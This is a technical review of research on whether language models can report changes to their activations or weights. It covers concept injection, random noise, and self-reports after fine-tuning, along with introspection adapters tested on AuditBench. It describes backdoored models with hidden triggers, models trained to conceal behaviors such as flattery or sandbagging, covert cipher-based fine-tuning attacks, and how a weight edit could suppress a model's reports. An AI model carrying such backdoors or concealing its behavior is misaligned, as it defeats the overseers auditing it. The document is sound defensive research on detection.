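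Error-detecting and error-correcting codes follow the same rule. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If one or two of the three bits flip, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver can detect the error. But the receiver can't always correct it. It would change 011 to 111, which is right if one bit flipped but wrong if the sender sent 000 and two bits flipped. In general, if any two valid messages differ in at least d places, a code can detect up to d − 1 errors but is only guaranteed to correct fewer than d/2. This is why error-correcting memory can miscorrect three flipped bits.

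In the linear case, a few measurements can be enough to identify several changes. Bruckstein and colleagues note that if the entries of A are independent random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution for example, any set of columns no larger than the number of measurements is almost certain to be linearly independent. Six such measurements would be enough to identify any three changes among a billion weights, provided that the defender knew A and measured without error. But a billion weights have more than 10²⁶ possible triples, and the general problem of finding the smallest explanation is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every matrix.

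For some matrices, Candes and Tao can find the right explanation efficiently. They use an ordinary optimization program to look for the explanation with the smallest total size of changes, rather than the fewest changes, and prove that this gives the right answer under a somewhat stricter condition on the columns. They apply the method to correcting errors in a message encoded at twice its original length with a random matrix. Their proof covers errors in about 0.02 percent of the entries, but in their experiments the method recovered the message exactly with up to about 17 percent of the entries corrupted.

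Reading the stored weights directly is the simplest case. Each measurement then depends on one weight, so the columns are independent and changes cannot mask one another, however many there are.

### Changes that interact

The effects of changes to a neural network's weights do not add up, because a signal passes through one set of weights after another. For example, if an output equals w1 × w2 and the original weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Changing only w1 to 3 gives 9, and changing only w2 to 2 gives 4. Making both changes gives 3 × 2 = 6, the original output.

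Adding the separate effects, +3 and −2, would predict an output of 7. If the weights change by d1 and d2, the full change in the output is

d1w2 + w1d2 + d1d2.

The first two terms are the separate effects. The last is the interaction, which here is 1 × (−1) = −1 and cancels their sum. A defender who measured each weight's effect separately and used the linear equation would expect to detect this pair of changes, but the output doesn't change.

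If w1 and w2 affect nothing else, this pair of changes is harmless because the new weights have the same effect as the old ones. The changes can matter if another part of the network also uses w1. The defender would then have to measure something that depends on that part.

Interactions also affect the search for the cause of a known behavior. Suppose the defender has both the original and the altered model and knows that the altered one redirects web requests. The defender can undo each change separately in the altered model and see whether the redirect disappears, or add each change separately to the original and see whether the redirect appears. The table shows the results in three cases, where a, b, c and d are changes.

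| What causes the redirect | Adding one change to the original | Undoing one change in the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Either a or b | Redirect appears | Redirect remains |
| a and b together | No redirect | Redirect disappears |
| a and b together, or c and d together | No redirect | Redirect remains |

When either a or b is enough to cause the redirect, undoing one leaves the other to cause it, so both seem irrelevant. Adding them one at a time reveals both. When the redirect needs a and b together, adding them one at a time reveals neither, but undoing either one stops it. A defender who tries both approaches will find the cause in each of these cases. Both approaches fail in the last row, because no single change is sufficient or necessary for the redirect.

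Reiter's hitting sets describe which changes the defender has to undo. The combinations that cause the redirect are {a, b} and {c, d}. To stop it, the defender has to undo at least one change from each combination, so the smallest repairs are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}.

The defender may not have to test every pair. The defender can start with the altered model and undo the changes one at a time, restoring a change only if undoing it stops the redirect. In the last case, undoing a and then b leaves the redirect in place, but undoing either c or d then stops it, so the search ends with {c, d}. The defender can then permanently undo c, restore the other changes and search again, which finds {a, b}. Undoing both a and c stops the redirect. With 1,000 changes, each search takes 1,000 tests, compared with 499,500 for testing every pair.

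This shortcut works only if adding a change never suppresses the redirect. Suppose another change, e, blocks the redirect. The altered model then behaves normally, so the defender has no reason to start a search. If someone later removes e, perhaps through ordinary fine-tuning, the redirect appears.

### What is different about neural networks

Circuit diagnosis starts with a list of parts and their connections. De Kleer and Williams note that designers usually limit the interactions between parts, which keeps conflicts small. A neural network has no natural list of parts. An investigator can treat neurons, matrices or layers as the parts, but one behavior may depend on many of them. Because all layers share the residual stream, the prediction that the final answer will be right depends on every layer. If the answer is wrong, the conflict includes every layer and does little to localize the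 fault.

The theory also needs a correct description of how each part should behave. A multiplier given 2 and 3 should output 6, but nobody has a similar rule for what the MLP in layer 12 should add to the residual stream. Even the whole model may not have a single correct output, since many different replies to a prompt can be acceptable.

A defender who has the original model can fill much of this gap by giving the same input to the old and new versions of one layer and comparing the results. A difference points to a change in that layer, however many other layers have changed. Matching results don't prove that the layer is unchanged, because the input may not contain the trigger. De Kleer and Williams allow for parts that fail only on some inputs, but their method takes the inputs as given and chooses where to measure. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also has to find an input that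 contains it.

Assuming few faults is reasonable for an edit to one neuron, but not for a full fine-tune like the one in Bulut's models, which can change every weight. In that case, the guarantee for small numbers of changes does not reduce the number of measurements needed. Even if the effects were linear, determining all the changes from outputs would take at least one independent measurement per changed weight.

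A change can still be simple when described another way. Bruckstein and colleagues give the example of a photograph, which may have few zero-valued pixels but can often be stored as a small number of wave patterns. A LoRA adapter's low-rank change is simple in a similar way. If an investigator can find a description with few parts, the theory may apply to those parts instead of the individual weights. For a full fine-tune, nothing guarantees that such a description exists, or that one of its parts will contain the unauthorized behavior and nothing else.

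## Experiments that ask models about altered activations

Many experiments have tested whether a language model can report changes to its activations. Changes to activations are easier to study than changes to weights because an experimenter can make them for a single run, knows exactly what changed, and can ask the same model the same question without the change.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025) introduced the main method, concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find a vector for the concept of bread, for example, the experimenter prompts the model with "Tell me about bread" and records the residual stream at one layer, just before the model starts to answer. Subtracting the average of the same recordings for many other words leaves a vector that roughly represents bread. Adding enough of this vector to the residual stream while the model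 writes, a technique known as steering, makes the model drift toward the subject of bread.

In a new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in some trials. The experimenter then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. In an injection trial, the experimenter multiplies the bread vector by a chosen strength and adds it at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. In a control trial, the experimenter uses the same prompt but adds nothing. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names it correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer the injection from its own words.

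Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best setting, a moderate strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, but their actual false positive rate could still be up to about 3 percent. At that rate, if 1 run in 1,000 were altered, fewer than 1 percent of alarms would be correct.

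The 20 percent detection rate also depends on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the injection. Random vectors also had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. Accidental damage to a model may resemble a random vector more than a concept vector.

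An injection can also make a model misreport a different change. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind, but the experimenter replaces its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say that word, the model usually calls it an accident. If the experimenter also injects the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the replaced answer, Opus 4.1 is more likely to claim that it chose the word, and it makes up a reason.

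Lindsey ran these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for current Claude models. Later studies used open models, whose weights anyone can download, so outside researchers can alter their activations.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only from the intermediate results it had stored for the earlier text.

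With a plain question, the probability of a "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

The model's intermediate layers carried a signal of the injection even when the model answered no. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

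No prompt worked best in every case. Across 24 combinations of question and document, the average of the true positive and true negative rates ranged from below chance to 84 percent. One of the best combinations paired a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient with a page of meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell from 75 to 38 percent with the document that had helped Qwen.

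Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 27B that might explain this kind of suppression. They used a tool that breaks the activity of MLP layers into many features. Some features in late layers, called gates, push the model toward answering no by default. An injected concept activates features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injection. When the researchers reset the gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent, which shows that the gates help cause the reports.

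The tendency to answer no comes from the later stages of training. The base version of Gemma, which has not been trained as an assistant, reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish the model from each stage of training, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

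Modest changes to the model can greatly increase how often it detects altered activations. Refusals in chat models depend largely on one direction in the activations. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They also trained a vector that the model adds to one layer in every run. It raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts that were not in the vector's training data, and false alarms stayed at zero.

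Researchers can also fine-tune models to notice steering, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) did in *Steering Awareness*. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite a detection rate of 95.5 percent with no false positives for one of these models, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They point out that such training may install a new mechanism for the task instead of strengthening a general ability to introspect. Such a mechanism could still help a defender, but if it is specific to steering vectors, it may miss other kinds of alteration.

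### Random disturbances

A concept vector has a meaning, so a model may mention the concept without detecting the alteration. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this problem by using alterations with no meaning. They either set random activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise. Both alterations were applied in every layer, but only at the words of one sentence. The eight models they tested have 8 to 36 billion weights and include the recent Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

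When shown two sentences and asked which one the researchers had disturbed, every model reached at least about 80 percent accuracy once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100 percent. At moderate strengths, the models also answered other questions correctly at least 95 percent of the time, such as which sentence was about animals, so they were not simply choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

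When asked a yes-or-no question about a single sentence, the models had no other sentence to compare it with. They reported a disturbance in at most 12.6 percent of undisturbed cases. At the strongest disturbances that still let them answer simple questions, most models detected at least 66 percent of dropout cases and 96 percent of noise cases. OLMo 3.1 32B rarely reported a disturbance in this test, although it could almost always tell which of two sentences contained one. The cause was again preference optimization, which had made the model more likely to answer no to any question without a clear answer.

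Telling dropout from noise was much harder. Only two Qwen models got more accurate at this as the disturbance grew, although most of the others could learn the difference from a few labeled examples in the prompt.

### What a "yes" can mean

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Godet in which steering Mistral-22B increased "yes" answers about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey tested for this by injecting concepts before unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. In a similar check by Fornasiere and colleagues, none of the models answered yes more than 17.1 percent of the time when the right answer was no, such as when asked whether an English sentence was in French.

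The result for Qwen2.5-Coder is less clear. Injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39 percentage points on the question about injections, and they had almost no effect on answers to plain factual questions. But they also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points on questions that often confuse people, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so some of the 39-point increase may come from general uncertainty.

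A shift toward "yes" cannot fully explain Gemma's reports. If one direction in the activations made the model say yes, a vector pointing along it would trigger a report and the opposite vector would not. Macar and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts. For each pair, they subtracted one concept vector from the other and tested both the resulting vector and its opposite. In 23 percent of the pairs, both vectors triggered a report.

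A second objection is that a model may notice something unusual without knowing what it is. Singh and colleagues summarize a study by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected injections but could not reliably name the injected concept, and tended to guess common words such as "apple". Macar and colleagues found that detection and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms in different layers. A defender could still use such a model to detect a change, but not to characterize it.

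A third objection is more serious for a defender because it concerns false alarms. Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the activations alone but put something odd in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, with few false alarms on ordinary prompts. But when the only choices were an injected thought or no change, both models often labeled the odd prompts as injected thoughts.

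The researchers then let the models choose between altered text, altered activations and no change. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose altered activations. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had changed and also could not tell the two kinds of alteration apart. The models may therefore be detecting anything unusual, whatever its source. If so, a false positive rate measured on ordinary control prompts would underestimate the rate in real use, where people write many strange prompts.

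Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where a model learns to predict labels computed from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words did about as well as the model. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell close to the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

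### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) combined most of these controls in one test. The study made more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models from seven developers, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Each trial starts with a question from an ordinary benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem. While the model processes the question, a program alters one part of the computation, usually the residual stream at layer 16. The program then prompts the model to report whether its computation changed, how sure it is, where the change was and what kind it was.

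Each altered run has a matching sham run with the same questions but no alteration. Ferrara also compared the targeted alteration with a random one meant to disturb the output equally, though the match was close for only one model. In another comparison, a separate copy of the model answers the questions after seeing only the visible text.

None of the models reliably distinguished altered runs from sham runs. The most precise result, from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, was an AUROC of about 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of runs in which both answers were usable. Ferrara estimates that any real advantage over chance is below 0.15 percentage points. The test of all eight models also found no detection overall, but it had only 508 usable pairs, with as few as 10 from some models. A broader set of tests on three models, which altered attention heads and other features at layers from 8 to 31, also found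 no reliable detection.

Ferrara also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the activations whether a run had been altered. The table compares the probes' results with the models' own reports.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered runs in which the model reported a change | 0% | 95% |
| Sham runs in which the model reported a change | 0% | 90% |
| AUROC of the reports in the larger test | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
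| Probe accuracy at the altered layer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Probe accuracy at the deeper layers tested | 100% | 100% |

Qwen always answered no and Mistral nearly always answered yes, so their answers carried almost no information about the alteration. The probes became more accurate in deeper layers and made no errors on 48 test cases, even near the end of the network, where the model forms its answer.

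To confirm that the test could detect correct reports, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a LoRA adapter on 400 altered and 400 sham examples. The fine-tuned model answered correctly in all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs of a new test. The new alterations used different random directions from those in training but were of the same kind and in the same layer, so the result doesn't show that the model would notice a different kind of change.

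The original Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence was lower in altered runs, averaging 62 percent compared with 86 percent in sham runs. Using this confidence to tell the runs apart gives an AUROC of 0.647.

Some models also responded to the random alterations. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38 percent of runs with a random alteration, 7 percent with the targeted one, and 5 percent of sham runs. Ferrara treats these rates as weaker evidence because they don't come from matched pairs. Still, they suggest that a rougher disturbance can affect a model's answer when a milder one does not.

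That may partly explain why Fornasiere and colleagues got such different results. They disturbed every layer across a whole sentence, while Ferrara altered one site at a time. They also read the model's choice directly from its next-token scores, while Ferrara's models had to write an answer in a fixed format. The format clearly mattered for Qwen3-14B, which located disturbed sentences perfectly for Fornasiere and colleagues. Ferrara had to exclude it because it reached its output limit while reasoning, before it gave an answer. Ferrara's result is therefore strong evidence about one way of altering and questioning these models, but weaker evidence about what they could report under other conditions.

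### From internal state to words

Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs when a model's internal state is turned into words. Several other results fit this explanation. In Qwen2.5-Coder the signal weakens in the last layers, in Gemma the gates favor "no", and in OLMo preference training makes a "yes" less likely. The large gains from small amounts of training also suggest that the signal was already there and that the training taught the model to report it.

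However, a successful probe does not prove that the model itself could use the signal. Researchers train the probe on hundreds of labeled examples of the exact alteration, while the model gets a question and no examples. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations at one of nine sentences and used a probe to identify which one. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. An untrained network cannot report anything, so the probe must be detecting traces of the altered sentence that attention carries to later positions.

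Rubin and colleagues then followed OLMo 3 32B through its training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a small part of the total, the probe reached 98 percent while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of this training, before any training as an assistant, the probe reached 99 percent and the model 90 percent. The model had learned to report information that the probe could read much earlier, but only in some conditions. When the researchers altered activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy was 38 percent.

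For a defender, reading the activations is therefore more promising than asking the model, if the defender has examples of the alteration to train a probe on. Other tools translate activations into text that a person or another program can check. Singh and colleagues mention one example, the "Activation Oracles" of Karvonen and colleagues, which are models trained to answer questions about activations given to them as input.

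### Locating an alteration in the text

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined detection and localization in one task. The model reads a prompt with ten labeled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or leave all ten alone, and the model has to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first token, so the model cannot use text it has already written as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. The table shows averages over six ways of labeling the words.

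| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These rates are for favorable cases, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below 10 percent. False alarms were also common. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named an altered word in 87 percent of the trials where no word had been altered.

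The study also traces these answers to specific attention heads, the many separate units that make up each attention block. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers largely controls whether the model names a position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly control which position it names.

To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues recorded the gate heads' outputs during an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs during an injection at another, then inserted both into a run without an injection. The models named the word from the router heads' recording in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the word from the gate heads' recording in only 3 to 5 percent. In a run with a real injection, restoring the gate heads' normal outputs made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the correct location.

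The location in this task is a place in the text. A defender can't use it to find which part of the model to inspect, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A damaged matrix in layer 20, for example, processes all ten words.

Ferrara asked models which layer the program had altered, which is closer to the defender's question. In 967 of 1,184 trials the models said they could not name a layer, and in another 129 they gave no usable answer. Only 88 answers contained a number, too few to show whether the models could localize a change by layer.

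### Why altered weights are a different problem

None of these experiments tested whether a model can detect a change to its weights. An altered weight is present in every run and at every word, whereas an injected vector affects only some words or only some runs, so the model may have normal activity nearby to compare the injection with.

Detection might still be possible after a small edit. If someone changes one matrix in an early layer, the later layers still have weights trained with the old matrix, and they might detect the edited matrix's output as unusual. A full fine-tune adjusts all the layers together, which makes such a mismatch less likely.

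A backdoor, by contrast, is hard to notice when its trigger is absent. When the company asks its coding model whether anyone has altered it, the question doesn't contain the trigger sentence about the Beech trial, so there may be little or nothing unusual to report.

Changing the weights can also change the part of the model that produces the report. Macar and colleagues raised Gemma's detection rate sixfold by removing one direction, and an attacker who can edit weights could try to lower it by strengthening the gates. Even training on unrelated material can affect the reports. After the researchers trained OLMo on ordinary preference pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, it reported injections 22 percentage points more often when there were none than when there were.

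When a model answers "yes," it may not be detecting a change to its weights. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Coder that they had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept, when they had only injected the concept into its activations. With the explanatory document in the prompt, the model distinguished injection trials from control trials with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent when they described the injection truthfully. The model detected a real alteration but wrongly agreed that its weights had changed. Fine-tuning might leave another kind of evidence, however, if a model can describe the behavior it has learned without noticing anything unusual in its activations.

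## Experiments that ask fine-tuned models what they learned

Fine-tuning a model to make risky choices can also change how it describes itself, even if the training data never mentions risk. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) call this behavioral self-awareness in *Tell Me About Yourself*. Such self-awareness could help a defender who doesn't know where a change is, because the defender would only have to ask the model what it does.

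### Self-reports without extra training

Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples that each offer two options, with the riskier one always the correct answer. The riskier option is never labeled as such (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*), yet the trained model identifies itself as a risk-taker. Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and these models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor.

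Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments with open models. A model trained to take risks described its own behavior correctly in every answer, and one trained to write insecure code described its own correctly in 82 percent of answers. Models trained to steer a conversation until the other person says a secret word were correct in 68 to 72 percent of answers.

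The questions helped these models a lot. One was "Do you write secure or insecure code?", with a one-word answer, and another listed ten words, including the secret one. A defender who doesn't know what changed can't ask questions this specific.

Wang and colleagues found a simple explanation for the reports about risk. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a LoRA adapter in a single layer and found that the adapter added almost the same vector to the activations whatever the text was about. For a model trained to play safe, they converted this vector into word scores, and the top words included "cautious" and "lowering". They suggest that the original model already has a general representation of caution and that fine-tuning pushes the activations toward it, which would change both the model's choices and its answers about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues also reproduced the reports about insecure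 code and secret words with a single vector each. The vectors were specific to their subject, and those from the risk experiment produced correct reports about code in at most 22 percent of answers.

Backdoors are harder for models to report. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only after a trigger, and it chose correctly in nearly all new examples, with and without the trigger. But it was less accurate than the original model when asked whether it had a backdoor, so the experiment did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' result.

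Naming the trigger is harder still. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tested models with five kinds of backdoor and scored them from 0 to 1 on naming their triggers. Models with only ordinary fine-tuning scored at most 0.008. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model when its guess brought out the hidden behavior raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1.00. Rewarding a guess requires someone to recognize the behavior when it appears, so the method could help a company find the trigger for a redirect it already knows about, but not discover the redirect.

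A behavior that affects many answers may be easier for a model to report. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites work by Vaugrante and colleagues on models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task. These models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings changed again after further training corrected the problem.

A model can also learn a behavior well before it can describe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models to choose products for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about attributes such as noise and price. Early in training, the 32-billion-weight model's choices correlated with the hidden preferences at 0.82, but its descriptions of the preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83,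 although none of the training examples involved self-reports. Smaller models learned to choose just as well but never learned to describe their choices. A model's failure to report anything unusual is therefore weak evidence that it has learned nothing unusual.

### Asking whether the weights were quantized

These questions are about behavior, but researchers have also asked models about the condition of their weights. Quantization suits this test because it slightly changes nearly every weight, and the experimenter knows which copies are quantized. *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization* (Poon and Xu, 2025) reported that many models can accurately detect their own quantization, especially with reference examples in the prompt. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) objects that the examples leaked the answers and that the earlier study did not compare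 its results with chance.

Izawa and colleagues asked four open models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits each weight had. Quantizing the models from 16 to 8 bits did not meaningfully change their answers. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely with the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues think the changes reflect generally worse performance rather than awareness of the damage. Showing the models their own earlier answers did not help.

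A linear probe on the activations could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model apart almost perfectly after the first quantized layer, and its accuracy stayed above 80 percent through the last one. Ferrara found a similar gap between probes and self-reports for altered activations.

Izawa and colleagues then trained a single LoRA adapter on all three versions of a model to answer the question about bits. Its answers were always correct for the quantization method used in training, but it failed on other methods. When a different method had produced the 8-bit model, the answer was always 16 bits. Accuracy also dropped steeply when the method stayed the same but the number of weights it rounds as a group changed. The adapter had learned to recognize particular patterns of rounding error, and an attacker's edit would leave a pattern it had never seen.

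### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Izawa and colleagues based their adapter on earlier methods that train models to describe the effects of fine-tuning. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2026) introduced one such method, Diff Interpretation Tuning. It trains a LoRA adapter that a defender can attach to a fine-tuned model before asking what the fine-tuning changed.

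The training requires many weight differences with known effects, so Goel and colleagues created them. For each one, they chose a topic, such as "Harry Potter", and had a language model answer a set of questions in the role of a Harry Potter fan. Fine-tuning the original model on these answers produced a weight difference labeled with that topic. They also trained each model to reveal its topic only in response to a trigger, a code number at the start of the prompt. If the number begins with the right three digits, the model works its topic into the answer. Otherwise, it answers normally. They made 4,760 weight differences, each with its own topic, and kept 100 of them for testing.

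Let Mᵢ be the original model with the i-th weight difference, and let A be the new adapter. The symbol ⊕ means adding an adapter to a model. The question q is always "What topic have you been trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct answer for model Mᵢ. Training adjusts A to minimize

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ ⊕ A),

where n is the number of training models. This loss is low when the correct answers are likely. All the models share the same adapter, and their own weights don't change during this training. Since the question is always the same, the adapter can give each model a different answer only by using the differences between their weights.

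A language model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For the 100 test topics, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When another model guessed the topic from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, the guesses scored only 1.38, because none of the questions contained the trigger. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training. It did well on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B but less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

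The method did not generalize to other kinds of behavior. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on models that had learned to write stories about a single news event. This adapter's task was to give the headline. The table shows how each adapter did on both tasks with Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
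| Question without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger's three digits instead of the topic. These adapters failed in all 100 tests on each of five models, which is no better than guessing. This may be because a model can recognize a trigger without storing it in a form that anyone can read back, just as a program that stores only a password's hash can check the password but can't reveal it. An adapter of this kind might show the company with the altered coding model that host names change, but not that the Beech sentence causes the change.

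### Introspection Adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to larger models and a much wider range of behaviors. They made 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. One model, for example, solves math problems correctly only when it receives a password, and another adds mistakes when someone asks it to fix spelling. Some categories involve harmless behavior, such as acting as a medical expert who puts safety first.

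The training objective is similar to that of Goel and colleagues. If M is the original model and Δᵢ is the weight difference that implants behavior i, the adapter A minimizes

L(A) = −E[log P(y | x, M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A)].

Here x is one of many general questions, such as whether the model does anything unusual for certain prompts, and y is a first-person description of behavior i. E is the average over the models, questions and descriptions. To reduce false reports, Shenoy and colleagues added a round of direct preference optimization. A language model scores the adapter's answers for accuracy, and the training favors the more accurate ones.

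They tested the adapter on *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026), a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behavior comes in four versions, which combine two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. A language model acting as the investigator questions a suspect model with the help of one auditing tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The investigation succeeds if any guess is right.

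With the introspection adapter, the investigator succeeded in 59 percent of cases. The next-best tool reached 53 percent, and the best white-box tool (one that uses the model's internal values) reached 44 percent. The adapter's lead may have almost disappeared since then. The current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0 percent for a tool in which a second model writes many passages for the suspect model to continue, but that version doesn't include the adapter, so the comparison is approximate. An investigator with no special tool succeeded in 35.5 percent of cases.

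All 56 models have a hidden behavior, and the investigator knows this. The success rates therefore measure how often the investigator identifies the behavior, not how often it would report one in a clean model. Some planted behaviors may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examined 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B and found that only 7 clearly showed their stated behavior. But in the main Llama set, Sheshadri and colleagues found that every model showed its behavior more strongly than the original Llama did.

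Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that imitate a covert attack through a company's fine-tuning service. These models answer harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain language. The training data looks harmless or is encrypted, so a person who reads it might not notice the attack. In each run, a program condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses. For 7 of the 9 models, at least one of five runs produced a correct guess, that the model complies with harmful requests. Across all models, 57.8 percent of runs produced one. The answers never mentioned the cipher.

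Larger models gave more accurate reports. When the behavior was new but belonged to a familiar category, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10 percent at every size. The models still did poorly on unfamiliar categories. As the number of training categories grew from one to seven, the 14-billion-weight model's rate rose from 20.5 to 64.4 percent on familiar categories but leveled off at about 10 percent on AuditBench.

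### False reports

The adapter has a high false positive rate. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original Llama, many of the behaviors it reported came from its training examples. They also tried it on two models that deliberately underperform on certain tests. It reported this kind of behavior in 33.0 percent of its answers about them, but also in 15.8 percent of its answers about AuditBench models that do not underperform.

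Including harmless models in the adapter's training set reduced its average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. Shenoy and colleagues think that training on many harmless behaviors makes the adapter less likely to report a harmful one.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the released adapter on seven fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behavior. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the behavior.

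| Hidden behavior | Share of questions with a correct report |
|---|---|
| Adds French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 1.00 |
| Formats its answer as a computer terminal session | 1.00 |
| Gives harmful advice when the prompt mentions the sea | 0.37 |
| Brings up German nationalism and its history | 0.33 |
| Gives false answers to direct questions | 0.08 |
| Rephrases word-counting tasks as requests for cooperation | Near 0 |
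| Answers entirely in French after a trigger | 0.00 |

The two perfect scores may overstate the adapter's ability. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed its likely training set from the released code and found both behaviors in it, though they could not confirm that the released adapter was trained on that set.

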